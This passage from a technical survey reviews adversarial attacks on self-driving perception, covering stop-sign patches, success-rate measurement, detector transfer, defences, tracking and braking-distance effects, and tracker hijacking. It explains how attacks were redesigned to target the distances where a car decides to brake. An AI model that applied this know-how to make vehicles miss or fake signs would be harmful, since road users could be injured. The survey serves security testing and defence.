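For physical access, V is 0.20, so E reaches only 0.91 even with the other scores at their maximum, and anything up to 1.05 counts as very low. Breier and Hou consider people who tamper with a car's electronics, but the same difficulty arises with road signs, where the attacker touches the sign but not the car. An analyst who calls this physical access must rate it very low, while one who calls it "adjacent" access would rate it medium under the simpler method.

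The remaining method adds points for time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment. A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and above 24 very low. Suppose the stop-sign attack takes an expert (6 points) up to a month (4), with easy access to the sign (1) and ordinary equipment (0). If the detector's weights are public, knowledge adds nothing and the total is 11, which is high feasibility. If the weights are confidential, knowledge adds 7 and feasibility falls to medium. If they are strictly confidential, it adds 11 and feasibility is low. If somebody then publishes a pattern that works on this detector, a layman can print it in a day, and the total drops to 1.

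Breier and Hou also compare attack paths. One path dominates another if it can cause at least the same harms and requires no more of any of the five factors. Taking down a stop sign requires no expertise and no knowledge of the detector, so it dominates the adversarial pattern if the only harm considered is a car running the line. This argument is a more exact form of the objection in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. The argument fails if the harms differ. A missing sign also endangers human drivers, who are likely to report it, whereas a readable sign with a pattern on it might mislead automated cars for weeks.

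### What a narrow scope leaves out

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) lists eight kinds of attack on vehicle vision. The stop-sign threat model covers one of them, evasion, in which the attacker manipulates the input of a finished model. That scope is sensible for one test, as long as nobody treats the result as evidence that the whole module is secure.

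Training data is an obvious omission. An attacker who plants altered images in the training set can teach the model to fail only when a chosen pattern appears. A test that never shows the pattern will not find the problem. Pavlitska and colleagues rate this attack as highly feasible because injecting images is easy, while Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues think that access to the data before training is hard to get. Both can be right, since a company that collects images from the internet is much more exposed than one that uses only its own recordings.

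The test may also ignore timing. Pavlitska and colleagues include an attacker who slows perception with flickering lights, and another who delays perception's output on its way to the planner. They rate the second as low risk, calling it an internal issue. Whether that rating is right depends on how well the car protects its internal communications.

In *Threat Modeling for Autonomous Driving*, Ma, a security engineer at the self-driving company PlusAI, argues that carmakers often don't know how well they protect the messages between software modules. He imagines a car whose middleware, the software that carries these messages, accepts them from any process on the computer without checking the sender. An attacker who reaches the middleware can send false data straight to the planner, however good the detector is. Analysts working from architecture diagrams would miss this, because the diagrams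 show that two modules communicate but not whether the code authenticates the messages or who can write to the shared memory.

Ma's example is hypothetical, and the attacker in it first needs a foothold on the car's computer. He also gives no figures for how often real analyses miss such interfaces. Still, Breier and Hou offer some support from real components. In seven of the ten published attacks they examined, the attacker used a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism. Ma mainly criticizes how companies carry out the analysis. He wants security engineers to read the code and probe the system before they finish the threat model, and then record what they find through the standard's process.

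A threat model scoped to the detector also leaves out maps and remote operators. If the car takes its stop lines from a map, false satellite signals can make it look for the line in the wrong place. Some automated vehicles rely on a remote operator who watches video and sends instructions over a network connection. An attacker who interferes with this connection could mislead the operator or block the instructions, and a test of the detector would not reveal it.

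### Assumptions to reopen at integration

Breier and Hou recommend reopening a decision when the architecture changes, when new attackers come into scope, or when somebody publishes an attack on the same family of components. Putting a tested detector into a car changes the architecture around it, so every assumption about the neighbouring parts needs to be rechecked.

The assumption that other sensors report correctly may fail even if the attacker never touches them. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe a 3D-printed traffic cone that neither the camera nor the lidar detected. The attacker needed only the same roadside access as before. If the planner uses lidar to catch the camera's errors, the integrated test has to include objects that cause both sensors to fail.

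The limits on knowledge and adaptation may change too. In a component-level test, the attacker may be unable to see the detector's output. Once the detector is in a car, anyone at the intersection can see whether the car stops. An attacker who cannot alter a pattern while it is up can watch how a few cars respond and later replace it with a better one.

Integration can also add harms. Ma points out that a safety monitor which stops the vehicle when something looks wrong gives an attacker a way to stop it on demand. A detector test might count flagging a suspicious input as a success for the defence, but if the flag stops a truck on a motorway, the threat model should list that harm first.

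## How the isolated test is run and what it measures

Once the threat model is settled, a component-level test usually follows the same steps. The tester measures the model's performance without an attack, defines what the attacker may change, searches for the most harmful change within those limits, and scores its effect over many viewing conditions. The tester then checks the result with a printed pattern and a real camera, and attacks any defence separately.

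### The clean baseline

The tester first fixes the exact model, including its weights, input resolution and confidence threshold. A detector discards boxes whose confidence falls below the threshold, so raising the threshold turns weak detections into misses even without an attack.

The tester then runs the model on unaltered inputs, and the results can be poor. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, photographed stop signs from a car in normal driving. The YOLO detector found the sign in only 30 of 100 photographs, partly because many signs were far away. An attack tested on the other 70 would appear to succeed even if it had no effect.

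### The dispute of 2017 and 2018

That paper started a dispute that still shapes how researchers run the test. Lu and colleagues printed altered stop signs on A4 sheets and photographed them from two distances. At 0.5 metres, one attack cut YOLO's detection rate from 65% to 29%. At 1.5 metres, the rates were 28% for the clean signs and 27% for the altered ones, so the attack no longer worked. The researchers also drove towards printed signs, and the detector rarely made a mistake on the altered signs that it didn't also make on clean ones. They concluded that a pattern works only from a narrow range of distances, and that a car that takes a majority vote over many frames would still detect the sign.

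Earlier work left open whether anyone could make a pattern that works from most viewpoints. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, made one by optimising it over many simulated viewpoints at once. They 3D-printed a turtle with such a pattern and photographed it from 100 different positions. An image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of the photographs. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a stop sign. Their classifier labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign from all 15 test positions, and in 84.8% of the frames they sampled from a moving car.

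Both groups had attacked classifiers, which label an image already cropped to the object. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran the sticker videos through two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as clean ones. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, they argued that close cropping had removed most of the variation in size and position that a detector has to handle.

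*Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, December 2017) describes three patterns that fooled Faster R-CNN. All three worked well in digital video. When printed, two worked only occasionally, while the third and most extreme worked better.

In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) adapted their earlier sticker method to detectors. They filmed a stop sign outdoors, starting 30 feet away and continuing until the sign left the frame. YOLO v2 missed the sign in 156 of 215 frames when a printed poster covered it, and in 146 of 230 when it carried stickers. These results show that the attack can fool a detector, but not how a car would respond.

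### Searching for the worst case

The idea that resolved the dispute, optimising over many views, is the expectation over transformation already described for printed patterns. A more general form, which covers any model and any kind of error, is

max over δ in S of E_{t∼T} [ L( f( t(x + δ) ), y ) ]

Here δ is the attacker's change to a clean object x, and S is the set of changes the threat model allows. A viewing condition t turns the altered object into the image a camera would record at a particular distance, angle and lighting, and the tester draws t from the distribution T. The loss L grows as the output of the model f gets further from the correct output y, and E averages the loss over T.

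The same change has to work everywhere in T, and Athalye and colleagues found that a wider T generally requires a more visible change. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) compared patterns optimised over different versions of T. A pattern optimised for a single view had almost no effect from other views. Including changes in position and perspective helped most, while including only blur and camera noise helped very little.

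A search can also miss the worst change that exists and return a much milder one, so passing a weak search is little evidence that a model is robust. One quick check, which Song and colleagues used for the power grid, is to compare the change the search found with random noise under the same limit. The noise should do less damage.

### Attack success rate

The tester reports the attack success rate, which is the share of images on which the attack produced the intended error. This rate depends on which images the tester chooses. The figures below are invented and describe a detector that performs poorly on distant signs.

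| Distance | Clean sign missed | Altered sign missed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 0% | 20% | 20 points |
| 10–20 m | 10% | 60% | 50 points |
| 20–30 m | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
| 30–40 m | 90% | 100% | 10 points |

Testers can report different success rates for the same sign on the same detector, depending on which part of the approach they film. With equal numbers of frames in each band, a tester who films the whole approach reports 65%. One who films only the last 20 metres reports 40%, and one who stops filming 20 metres from the sign reports 90%.

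Much of the spread in success rates comes from clean failures, which occur even without the pattern. After subtracting them, the average effect of the pattern is 30 percentage points over the whole approach, 35 in the near half and 25 in the far half. The tester who used only the far half reported the highest success rate but measured the smallest effect. Clean misses also inflated the 71.2% success rate in the earlier stop-sign study.

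Yuan and Zhang call the difference "attack gain". In their 2017 study, Eykholt and colleagues instead accounted for clean failures by counting only views in which the classifier read the clean sign correctly. The two methods can give very different results. In the invented 30–40 metre band, subtraction gives 10 percentage points, while the second method gives 100%, because the pattern hides the sign in all of the few frames where the detector would have found it. Publishing both the clean and the altered rates lets readers see what happened.

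Distance also affects the success rate in real data. One of the sticker designs in the 2017 study, made to look like graffiti, had a success rate of 66.7% over 15 camera positions. The stickers worked at three of the eight positions 5 or 10 feet from the sign and at all seven positions from 15 to 40 feet. The success rate also depends on which error the attacker intends. In one of the failures, the classifier labeled the sign "yield", which would have counted as a success for an attacker who wanted any answer except "stop".

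### Checking with a real camera

Testers who compare attacks only on digital images can choose one that works less well in the physical world. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) compares two patch designs for hiding vehicles from a detector that uses aerial images. The design that did better in digital images generally did worse in physical tests.

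Physical results are also noisy. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) reports tests over a range of distances and angles. The patches' effect tended to fade with distance but sometimes spiked, perhaps because of lighting or the camera's image processing. Measurements at a few widely spaced distances could miss such a spike.

Repeating a test gives a more precise estimate of an attack's success rate, but it takes many trials. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. Even with 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for a patch that worked in 10 of them runs from about 27% to 73%.

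Yuan and Zhang tried to test an attack pattern from more viewpoints without running more trials. They photographed a real scene, built a three-dimensional model of it, placed the pattern in the model and rendered the scene from new positions. To check the method, they attached printed patterns to seven objects, including three road signs, and took about 305 photographs per scene. The attack on an image classifier succeeded in 45.3% of the real photographs and 46.0% of the matching renderings.

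Those totals overstate the agreement because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. In nearly frontal views from beyond 3 metres, the real rate was 24.7% and the rendered rate 42.2%. The researchers therefore concentrated on shorter distances in their later experiments. Their method still predicted real results far better than pasting a reshaped pattern into a picture. For close views from a steep angle, pasting predicted a success rate of about 60%, while the printed pattern worked in 0.2% of the photographs.

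### From one detector to another

The results so far are for one model. Eykholt and colleagues optimised both patterns on YOLO v2. When they ran their 2018 outdoor videos through Faster R-CNN, the success rate fell from 72.5% to 40.2% for the poster and from 63.5% to 18.9% for the stickers. YOLO finds and labels objects in a single pass, while Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then labels them, so a pattern that exploits one may not affect the other.

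Later tests mostly fit that explanation. *AdvSerial* (2026) reports on patches for hiding pedestrians from roadside cameras. A patch made on YOLO v5 succeeded 87.1% of the time on YOLO v2, but patches made on YOLO detectors succeeded only 3.8% to 29.9% of the time on Faster R-CNN. Patches made on D-DETR, which uses a different kind of network called a transformer, succeeded about 74% of the time on YOLO models, while patches made on YOLO models succeeded 16.2% to 61.9% of the time on D-DETR.

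A shared architecture can matter more than a shared task in determining whether an attack on one model also works on another. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), images altered to attack a Faster R-CNN detector also worked against a similarly designed model that outlines objects, cutting its accuracy score from 19.8 to 1.5.

However, attacks can transfer between different designs. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports an average success rate of 95% on two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN. A low transfer rate for one pattern is weak evidence that a detector will resist another, so the tester has to attack each detector directly.

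### Defences and attackers who know them

To test a defence against an attacker who knows about it, the tester treats the defence as part of the model f and repeats the search against both together.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that attacks designed with full knowledge of a defence can substantially bypass existing defences. Among defences that find and remove the patch, SAC was easy to bypass, but PAD was largely unaffected. A defence that rebuilds the image with a random process also held up relatively well, because the randomness made the attacker's search harder. That protection may not last, since an attacker can average over the randomness much as they average over viewing conditions.

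*SpaNN* (2025) describes a defence that raises an alarm when an image contains an adversarial patch. Its developers tested it with patches designed to hide objects and avoid the alarm at once. As the patches got better at avoiding the alarm, their ability to hide objects fell faster than SpaNN's ability to detect the patches. The same patches also cut the detection rates of two rival defences well below what the rivals' own papers had reported against informed attackers, although the patches weren't designed for those defences.

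This suggests that the rivals' developers had not searched hard enough for attacks that beat their own defences. The same could be true of SpaNN, whose developers also designed the attack on it, since a defence deserves more trust after outsiders have tried to break it.

### OpenPilot and YOLO in 2025

In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested two models with several attacks and four families of defence. One model estimates the distance to the car in front and comes from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system on the market. The other was YOLOv8, which they set up to detect only stop signs. They edited the pixels of recorded video and stored images, and did not test anything physically.

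The distance error is the change in the model's estimate between the clean frame and its altered version. A positive error means that the car in front seems farther away. For stop signs, the table gives the share that the detector missed, calculated from the published recall.

| Change to the image | Distance error at 0–20 m | Distance error at 60–80 m | Stop signs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.30 m | 0.14 m | 36.9% |
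| FGSM (a single optimised step) | 18.34 m | 4.65 m | 39.0% |
| Auto-PGD (many optimised steps) | 34.45 m | 8.49 m | 10.7% |
| CAP-Attack (distance) or RP2 (signs) | 29.62 m | 6.83 m | 16.2% |

As expected, random noise had almost no effect on the distance estimates, the stronger search caused larger errors than the weaker one, and errors were largest at close range, where the car in front fills more of the image. However, these results are averages of signed errors, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel.

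In the stop-sign test, random noise made the detector miss more than three times as many signs as Auto-PGD did, although Auto-PGD is normally among the strongest attacks. Chen and colleagues suggest that Auto-PGD has limited effect when a detector looks for only one kind of object. A search poorly suited to the detector or a looser limit on the random noise could also explain the difference. Whatever the cause, the 10.7% result does not show how the detector would perform against a better search.

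Every defence had a drawback. Randomly resizing and padding the image cut the close-range distance error under Auto-PGD from 34.45 to 5.04 metres. But with this defence the error was between 4.5 and 5.1 metres under every attack, and even under harmless noise, so the defence itself probably caused most of the remaining error. At 60 to 80 metres, it made the car in front seem more than 20 metres closer than it was.

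Rebuilding the image with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, cut the close-range error to 4.98 metres. The rebuilding took one to two seconds per image, during which a car at 30 mph travels 13 to 27 metres.

The researchers also tried adversarial training, retraining the model on attacked images. Training on a mixture of attacks reduced the close-range error under Auto-PGD to 5.84 metres, but the same model was wrong by 43 metres on distant cars under random noise. Training on a single attack could make a model more vulnerable to a different one. After training on RP2 images alone, YOLOv8's detection score under FGSM fell from 72.7% to 40.8%.

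Chen and colleagues call adversarial training straightforward and effective, but their evidence for that is limited. They tested the retrained models on attacked images they had already made and did not search for new images that would fool each retrained model, as an attacker who knew about the retraining would.

### What the component report hands on

The people who test the full system need the error rate for each combination of distance, angle and light. The test report should list the rates for clean and altered frames side by side, with the number of frames used to calculate each. If the model estimates a quantity such as distance, the report should also give the direction and spread of the errors.

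The results of an isolated test should include the length of each unbroken run of misses, because a success rate does not show how long errors last. They should give this length in seconds as well as frames, since systems process images at different speeds. In the 2017 road test by Lu and colleagues, the detector processed two frames a second, so three misses in a row would have lasted about a second and a half.

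Confidence values show how narrowly an attack succeeded. With the graffiti stickers, the classifier once chose "speed limit 45" with a confidence of 0.25, just ahead of another wrong label at 0.18. From another position it chose the same label at 0.70, with "stop" at 0.08. Each counts as one success, but a slight change in the light could easily change the first result. The raw scores also let later testers work out what would happen at a different threshold.

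Finally, the report should list the untested conditions. For example, the 2017 drive-by tests took place on a straight road at up to 20 mph, and Yuan and Zhang left out weather, shadows and motion blur. Readers can't use a common standard to find such gaps, because Gupta and Passerone still describe standard datasets, measures and test procedures for vehicle vision as future work.

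## How tracking and braking distance absorb perception errors

A detector that misses a stop sign in one frame rarely changes what the car does, because the tracker keeps the sign on its list for a while. Most trackers accept an object once the detector has found it in H consecutive frames, and drop it once the detector has missed it in R consecutive frames. The first rule filters out false detections that last only a frame or two, and the second keeps an object on the list through brief misses.

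*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu et al., 2019) describes how a tracker follows objects from one frame to the next. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from noisy measurements, uses each object's last position and velocity to predict where it will appear next. The tracker matches the new detection boxes to these predictions, usually by how much they overlap, and then corrects each object's position and velocity.

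Jia and colleagues cite a recommendation to set R to two seconds of video and H to a fifth of a second, or R = 60 and H = 6 at 30 frames per second. Driving software can use much lower values, especially for R. Wang and colleagues list R = 6 and H = 4 for Baidu's Apollo, and R = 5 and H = 3 for an older version of Autoware. They also use a setting from a research paper, R = 40 and H = 4.

### Six misses in a row, or forty

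Suppose an attack hides the sign in 90% of frames, independently in each frame. The detector then has a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of missing the sign in all of six given frames, and a 1.5% chance (0.9⁴⁰) of missing it in all of forty. If the attack hides the sign in 98% of frames, the chance for forty frames rises to 45%.

Those are the chances for one particular stretch of frames, but an approaching car goes through many overlapping stretches. If p is the share of frames missed, the attacker would have to wait, on average, (1 − pᴿ) / ((1 − p)pᴿ) frames for the first unbroken run of R misses.

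| Frames missed | Chance of 6 misses in a given 6 frames | Average wait for 6 in a row | Chance of 40 misses in a given 40 frames | Average wait for 40 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | 126 frames | practically 0% | trillions of frames |
| 90% | 53% | 9 frames | 1.5% | 667 frames |
| 98% | 89% | 6 frames | 45% | 62 frames |

A car at 30 mph covers the last 45 metres in about 3.4 seconds, or 67 frames at 20 frames per second. With R = 6, a 90% attack would almost certainly make the tracker drop the sign in that time. With R = 40, the car would usually cover the 45 metres before the tracker dropped the sign.

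Jia and colleagues argue that with R = 60 an attack on the detector needs a success rate above 98%, because even one detection in sixty frames resets the count. That threshold applies when the attack's failures are spread evenly. An attack with a much lower average success rate could still work if the frames in which the detector missed the object were consecutive.

The R rule also protects only a sign that the tracker has already accepted. If the pattern works from the moment the sign comes into view, the attacker only has to prevent H detections in a row, which is far easier. At a 90% miss rate, the chance of detecting the sign in all of a given four frames is 0.01%, so the tracker would probably never accept it. Even at a 50% miss rate, acceptance would take 30 frames on average, and at 30 mph and 20 frames per second the car travels 20 metres in that time.

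### Misses come in streaks

Real frames are not independent, because neighbouring frames look alike. At 30 mph and 20 frames per second, the car moves only about 70 centimetres from one frame to the next. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) notes that the standard tracking model assumes independence over time, although detections at nearby moments are "highly correlated".

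Suppose the overall miss rate is still 90%, but each miss is followed by another 98% of the time. The chance of missing the sign in all of a given forty frames is then 41%, compared with 1.5% if frames were independent. Detections cluster too, because the overall rate stays at 90% only if each detection is followed by another 82% of the time. This raises the chance of four detections in a given four frames from 0.01% to 5.5%. Streaks therefore make it easier for the attacker to get an accepted sign dropped, but harder to keep a new one from being accepted.

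Simulations also support the emphasis on streaks. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a simulated car followed another vehicle, and the length of the gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the overall share of frames with a detection. The car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if the gaps were short enough.

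A detection gap can also cause a collision after it ends. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes highway simulations in which the vehicle ahead was undetected for more than 0.4 seconds. In 27.3% of runs, a collision occurred after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object and began braking an average of 0.6 seconds late.

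### Braking distance and the system-critical range

Whether a streak matters depends on where the car is when it happens. A car that brakes at a constant deceleration a from speed v stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so the distance it covers is

d = (v/2) × (v/a) = v² / (2a).

At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the braking distance is 15 metres. Wang and colleagues use 6 m/s² as a car's maximum deceleration and 3.4 m/s² as a safe rate.

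| Speed | Distance at 6 m/s² | Distance at 3.4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10 m | 18 m |
| 30 mph | 15 m | 26 m |
| 35 mph | 20 m | 36 m |

Waiting for four detections also adds to the distance the car needs to stop. At 20 frames per second, the wait takes 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels another 2.7 metres. Even with hard braking, the detector then has to start finding the sign about 18 metres away.

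An engineer can combine the tracker's limit and the braking distance to calculate how many consecutive misses lead to a crash. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) does this for a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracker loses the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and by the paper's calculation five more lead to a crash, for a total of fourteen. The same number of misses scattered over the approach may have no effect.

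Wang and colleagues use the term system-critical range for the distances at which an attack on the detector matters. The range starts at the minimum braking distance, because a car that first detects the sign any closer cannot stop in time. They end it at the farthest distance where the detector at least occasionally finds a clean sign, since an attack can make little difference beyond that point.

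This critical range changes with speed, which helps explain why the ShapeShifter pattern described earlier made the simulated car run the stop line only at 10 mph. The pattern hid the sign within 10 metres. At 30 mph, the car has to start braking before it gets that close. At 10 mph, it needs less than 2 metres to brake, so most of the stretch where the pattern works lies inside the critical range.

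### The 2023 stop-sign tests

In their stop-sign study, Wang and colleagues first tested attacks that other researchers had designed without this range in mind. They used the most effective published attack they could find against each of four kinds of detector, and added a second attack on YOLO v3. The overall component success rates were 71.2% for RP2 on YOLO v2, 53.1% for SIB and 53.3% for FTE on YOLO v3, 41.0% for FTE on YOLO v5, and 5.2% for SIB on Faster R-CNN. The Faster R-CNN figure may be low because they used the original sign images on a differently trained copy of the detector.

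The researchers filmed along the path a car would drive because earlier teams had moved the camera straight towards the sign, which no car does. In the simulator, the driving software combined a standard Kalman-filter tracker, Apollo's lane-following planner and OpenPilot's speed controller. None of the attacks caused a violation in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

For YOLO v2, the absence of violations at the higher speeds is hard to reconcile with the braking distances. At 35 mph the car needs 20 metres to stop, and this detector never found even the clean sign beyond 20 metres, so the car should have crossed the line even without an attack. In a later comparison, Wang and colleagues include only speeds at which the car always obeyed the clean sign, which leaves just 25 mph for YOLO v2. The reliable result for the 71.2% attack is therefore zero violations in ten runs, which is compatible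 with a true violation rate of up to about 26%.

The researchers then redesigned the attacks in two ways. First, they corrected the mix of sign sizes used in training. Earlier attackers had sampled sizes evenly, but when a car approaches at constant speed, the sign is distant and appears small in most frames. A sign of real width L at distance D has width s = fL/D in the image, where f is the camera's focal length. The number of frames at each size is therefore proportional to 1/s², so a size half as large should get four times the weight. Second, they trained only on sizes in the system-critical range, so that the pattern did not have to work at distances where success would not help the attacker.

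| Attack and detector | Overall success | Success in critical range | Violations at 25 mph | Violations at 30 mph | Violations at 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 33.1% → 84.6% | 0% → 100% | not compared | not compared |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 33.8% → 65.6% | 0% → 40% | 0% → 100% | not compared |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 26.6% → 57.4% | 0% → 10% | 0% → 80% | 0% → 100% |

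Averaged over these cases, correcting the sizes alone produced violations in about 20% of runs, restricting the range alone in about 28%, and both together in about 70%. The 10% violation rate for YOLO v5 at 25 mph also required smoothing the pattern.

RP2's overall success rate rose by less than 17 percentage points, but violations rose from none of the runs to all ten. The reason is how detection rates vary with distance. The published averages for the critical range match the three distance bands from 5 to 20 metres.

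| Distance to the sign | Clean sign missed | Original RP2 sign missed | Redesigned RP2 sign missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 0% | 10.0% | 65.8% |
| 10–15 m | 28.7% | 23.8% | 88.0% |
| 15–20 m | 68.7% | 65.4% | 100% |
| Average | 32.5% | 33.1% | 84.6% |

Within the critical range, the original pattern raised the average miss rate by less than one percentage point. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one. The attack therefore left the tracker and brakes almost no extra errors to absorb, and the component score of 71.2% had greatly overstated its effect.

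The redesigned pattern reduced detections at the distances where the car had to decide whether to brake. With H = 4 and independent frames, the chance of detecting the sign in four given consecutive frames between 10 and 15 metres was about one in three for the original sign and about 0.02% for the redesigned one. The car's earlier tolerance was therefore no defence, because it had depended on attackers not knowing, or not caring, which distances mattered. Anyone who knows the car's approximate speed and braking can work out those distances.

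The original attacks did cause violations under some settings. Wang and colleagues repeated the YOLO v5 test at 35 mph with gentler braking of 3.4 m/s². The original FTE pattern caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's, compared with none under hard braking. With gentler braking, the car needs to start braking at 36 metres, where the pattern hid the sign in practically every frame. The redesigned attack caused violations in at least 90% of runs under every combination of tracker and braking.

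Violations also occurred with pedestrians. In a similar test, the simulated car hit a pedestrian wearing an existing adversarial T-shirt in 47% of runs and one wearing the redesigned version in 82%. The comparison does not include a pedestrian in an ordinary shirt, so the detectors' normal misses may have caused some of those collisions.

All of these driving results come from a simulator, and the attacker knew the detector's weights. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) later tested a pattern made with the redesigned method in another simulator, with a different rule for accepting a sign. The car began to stop after three detections within a short window, two of them consecutive. It stopped safely for a clean sign at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. With the pattern on the sign and no defence, it missed more stops as speed increased. At 40 km/h, it still missed more than 10% of stops when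 the pattern's brightness fully matched its surroundings, which weakened the attack.

Wu and colleagues also built a defence that relies on the tracker. It switches on extra detectors when a tracked sign is missed three times in a row. This prevented every missed stop at speeds up to 35 km/h but allowed a rare one at 40 km/h, where the car had fewer frames in which to establish a track and less spare distance to absorb the delay. The defence is not triggered if the pattern hides the sign from the start, because the tracker never accepts a track that could then be lost. A version that ran the extra detectors continuously had no missed stops.

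### Turning the tracker against the car

An attacker can also exploit the tracker's memory, as in the tracker hijacking method of Jia and colleagues. For a frame or more, a pattern on the back of a vehicle makes the detector replace the vehicle's true bounding box with a false one slightly to the side. The false box is close enough for the tracker to match it to the existing track, so the Kalman filter treats the shift as sideways motion.

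When the attack stops, the track keeps moving in the false direction. If it has moved far enough, the vehicle's true bounding box no longer matches the track. The tracker then keeps the false track for up to R frames and starts a new track for the real vehicle only after H frames. With R = 60 and H = 6 at 30 frames per second, the car behind would track a phantom for up to two seconds and lose the real vehicle for 0.2 seconds.

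Jia and colleagues tested the method on 20 clips of real driving, using YOLO v3. In ten clips they tried to make a parked vehicle seem to pull into the road, and in the other ten they tried to make a vehicle ahead seem to leave it. The attack needed two to three consecutive frames on average, and with three frames it succeeded nearly every time. Merely erasing the vehicle from the same number of frames worked at most 25% of the time.

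These were digital edits to recorded video, and success meant that the vehicle no longer matched its old track, not that a car braked or crashed. The phantom looks like the more serious of the two scenarios because a two-second false track in the car's path could easily trigger hard braking. The real vehicle disappears for only 0.2 seconds, half as long as the gaps that delayed braking in the 2025 highway simulations. Keeping unmatched tracks for longer makes real objects harder to erase, but it also makes false ones last longer.

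A detector test that counts only missed objects would not reveal this weakness. *Adversarial Tracking* (2026) argues for testing at the tracking level for a related reason: altered images can break one object's track into fragments and create tracks for objects that don't exist.

### Signs that commercial cars remember

The trackers described so far keep objects in memory for only a few seconds, but most of the four production cars that Wang, Xie and colleagues tested kept a sign in memory for much longer. The four came from a list of five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. To protect the manufacturers, they did not reveal which car they left out or which result belongs to which car.

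The memory ends when the car passes the sign's position, however long that takes. This suits the function's purpose, because a stop sign matters until the car reaches it, and the cars that recognised speed limits displayed a new limit only as they passed the sign.

Only two of the 30 attack combinations succeeded, and both hid the stop sign from the same car. That car was the only one that recognised both stop signs and speed-limit signs, and no attack hid the speed-limit sign from it. The researchers could not tell why its stop-sign function was so much weaker, and they reported the results to the manufacturer.

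The low speed probably made the attacks harder. At 5 mph a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres of the test approach. A car with a memory needs at most one second to store a sign, so it gets at least 22 chances, compared with about four at 30 mph. If an attack had a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each one-second stretch, independently of the others, it would succeed on about 9% of approaches at 5 mph and two-thirds at 30 mph. The failed attacks in the car park are therefore weaker evidence about ordinary roads than they first appear.

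Wang, Xie and colleagues based two new measures on this kind of calculation. The measures quantify the contrast described earlier, in which the same 50% component score can mean complete failure at hiding a sign and complete success at faking one.

Let d be the distance over which the detector can find the sign, v the car's speed and t the shortest time it needs to memorise a sign. The approach then contains d/(vt) chances to memorise it. With the approach divided into n equal distance bands, each band contains k = d/(nvt) chances, and

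hiding success = f₁ᵏ × f₂ᵏ × … × fₙᵏ

faking success = 1 − (1 − g₁)ᵏ × (1 − g₂)ᵏ × … × (1 − gₙ)ᵏ

Here f and g are the component success rates for hiding and faking in each band. Hiding must succeed at every chance, while faking needs to succeed only once. If each works half the time and the car has five chances, hiding succeeds on 3% of approaches and faking on 97%. When the component rates are equal, faking is never harder than hiding, because an attack that succeeds every time also succeeds at least once.

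The researchers applied the measures to SIB, which has a hiding and a faking version. They measured printed patterns outdoors and averaged the results over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and memorising times of up to one second.

| SIB attack | Average component success | Calculated success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding, on the detector used to make it | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Faking, on the detector used to make it | 29.1% | 87.6% |
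| Hiding, on six other detectors | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Faking, on six other detectors | 31.7% | 64.2% |

The hiding version is well ahead on the original detector by component scores, but the new measures reverse the order. The other two hiding attacks did worse than SIB on the detectors used to make them. RP2 fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, and FTE from 47.5% to 5.2%.

The values in the right-hand column are calculated, not measured on cars. The formulas assume that the share of frames in which an attack works equals its chance of working for a whole memorising period, and that these periods are independent, so the general direction is more reliable than the exact percentages. If a car can store a sign from a single good frame, hiding is even harder than calculated. If it needs an unbroken series of detections, one miss can spoil the series, which makes hiding easier and faking harder.

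Later tests on real cars are consistent with this. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* reports that patterns resembling logos or graffiti made two commercial systems recognise a false sign 97% of the time. In a simulator, the same method caused an unnecessary emergency stop in every run. However, the attack was newer and better than those in the earlier car tests, so memory may not explain the whole difference.

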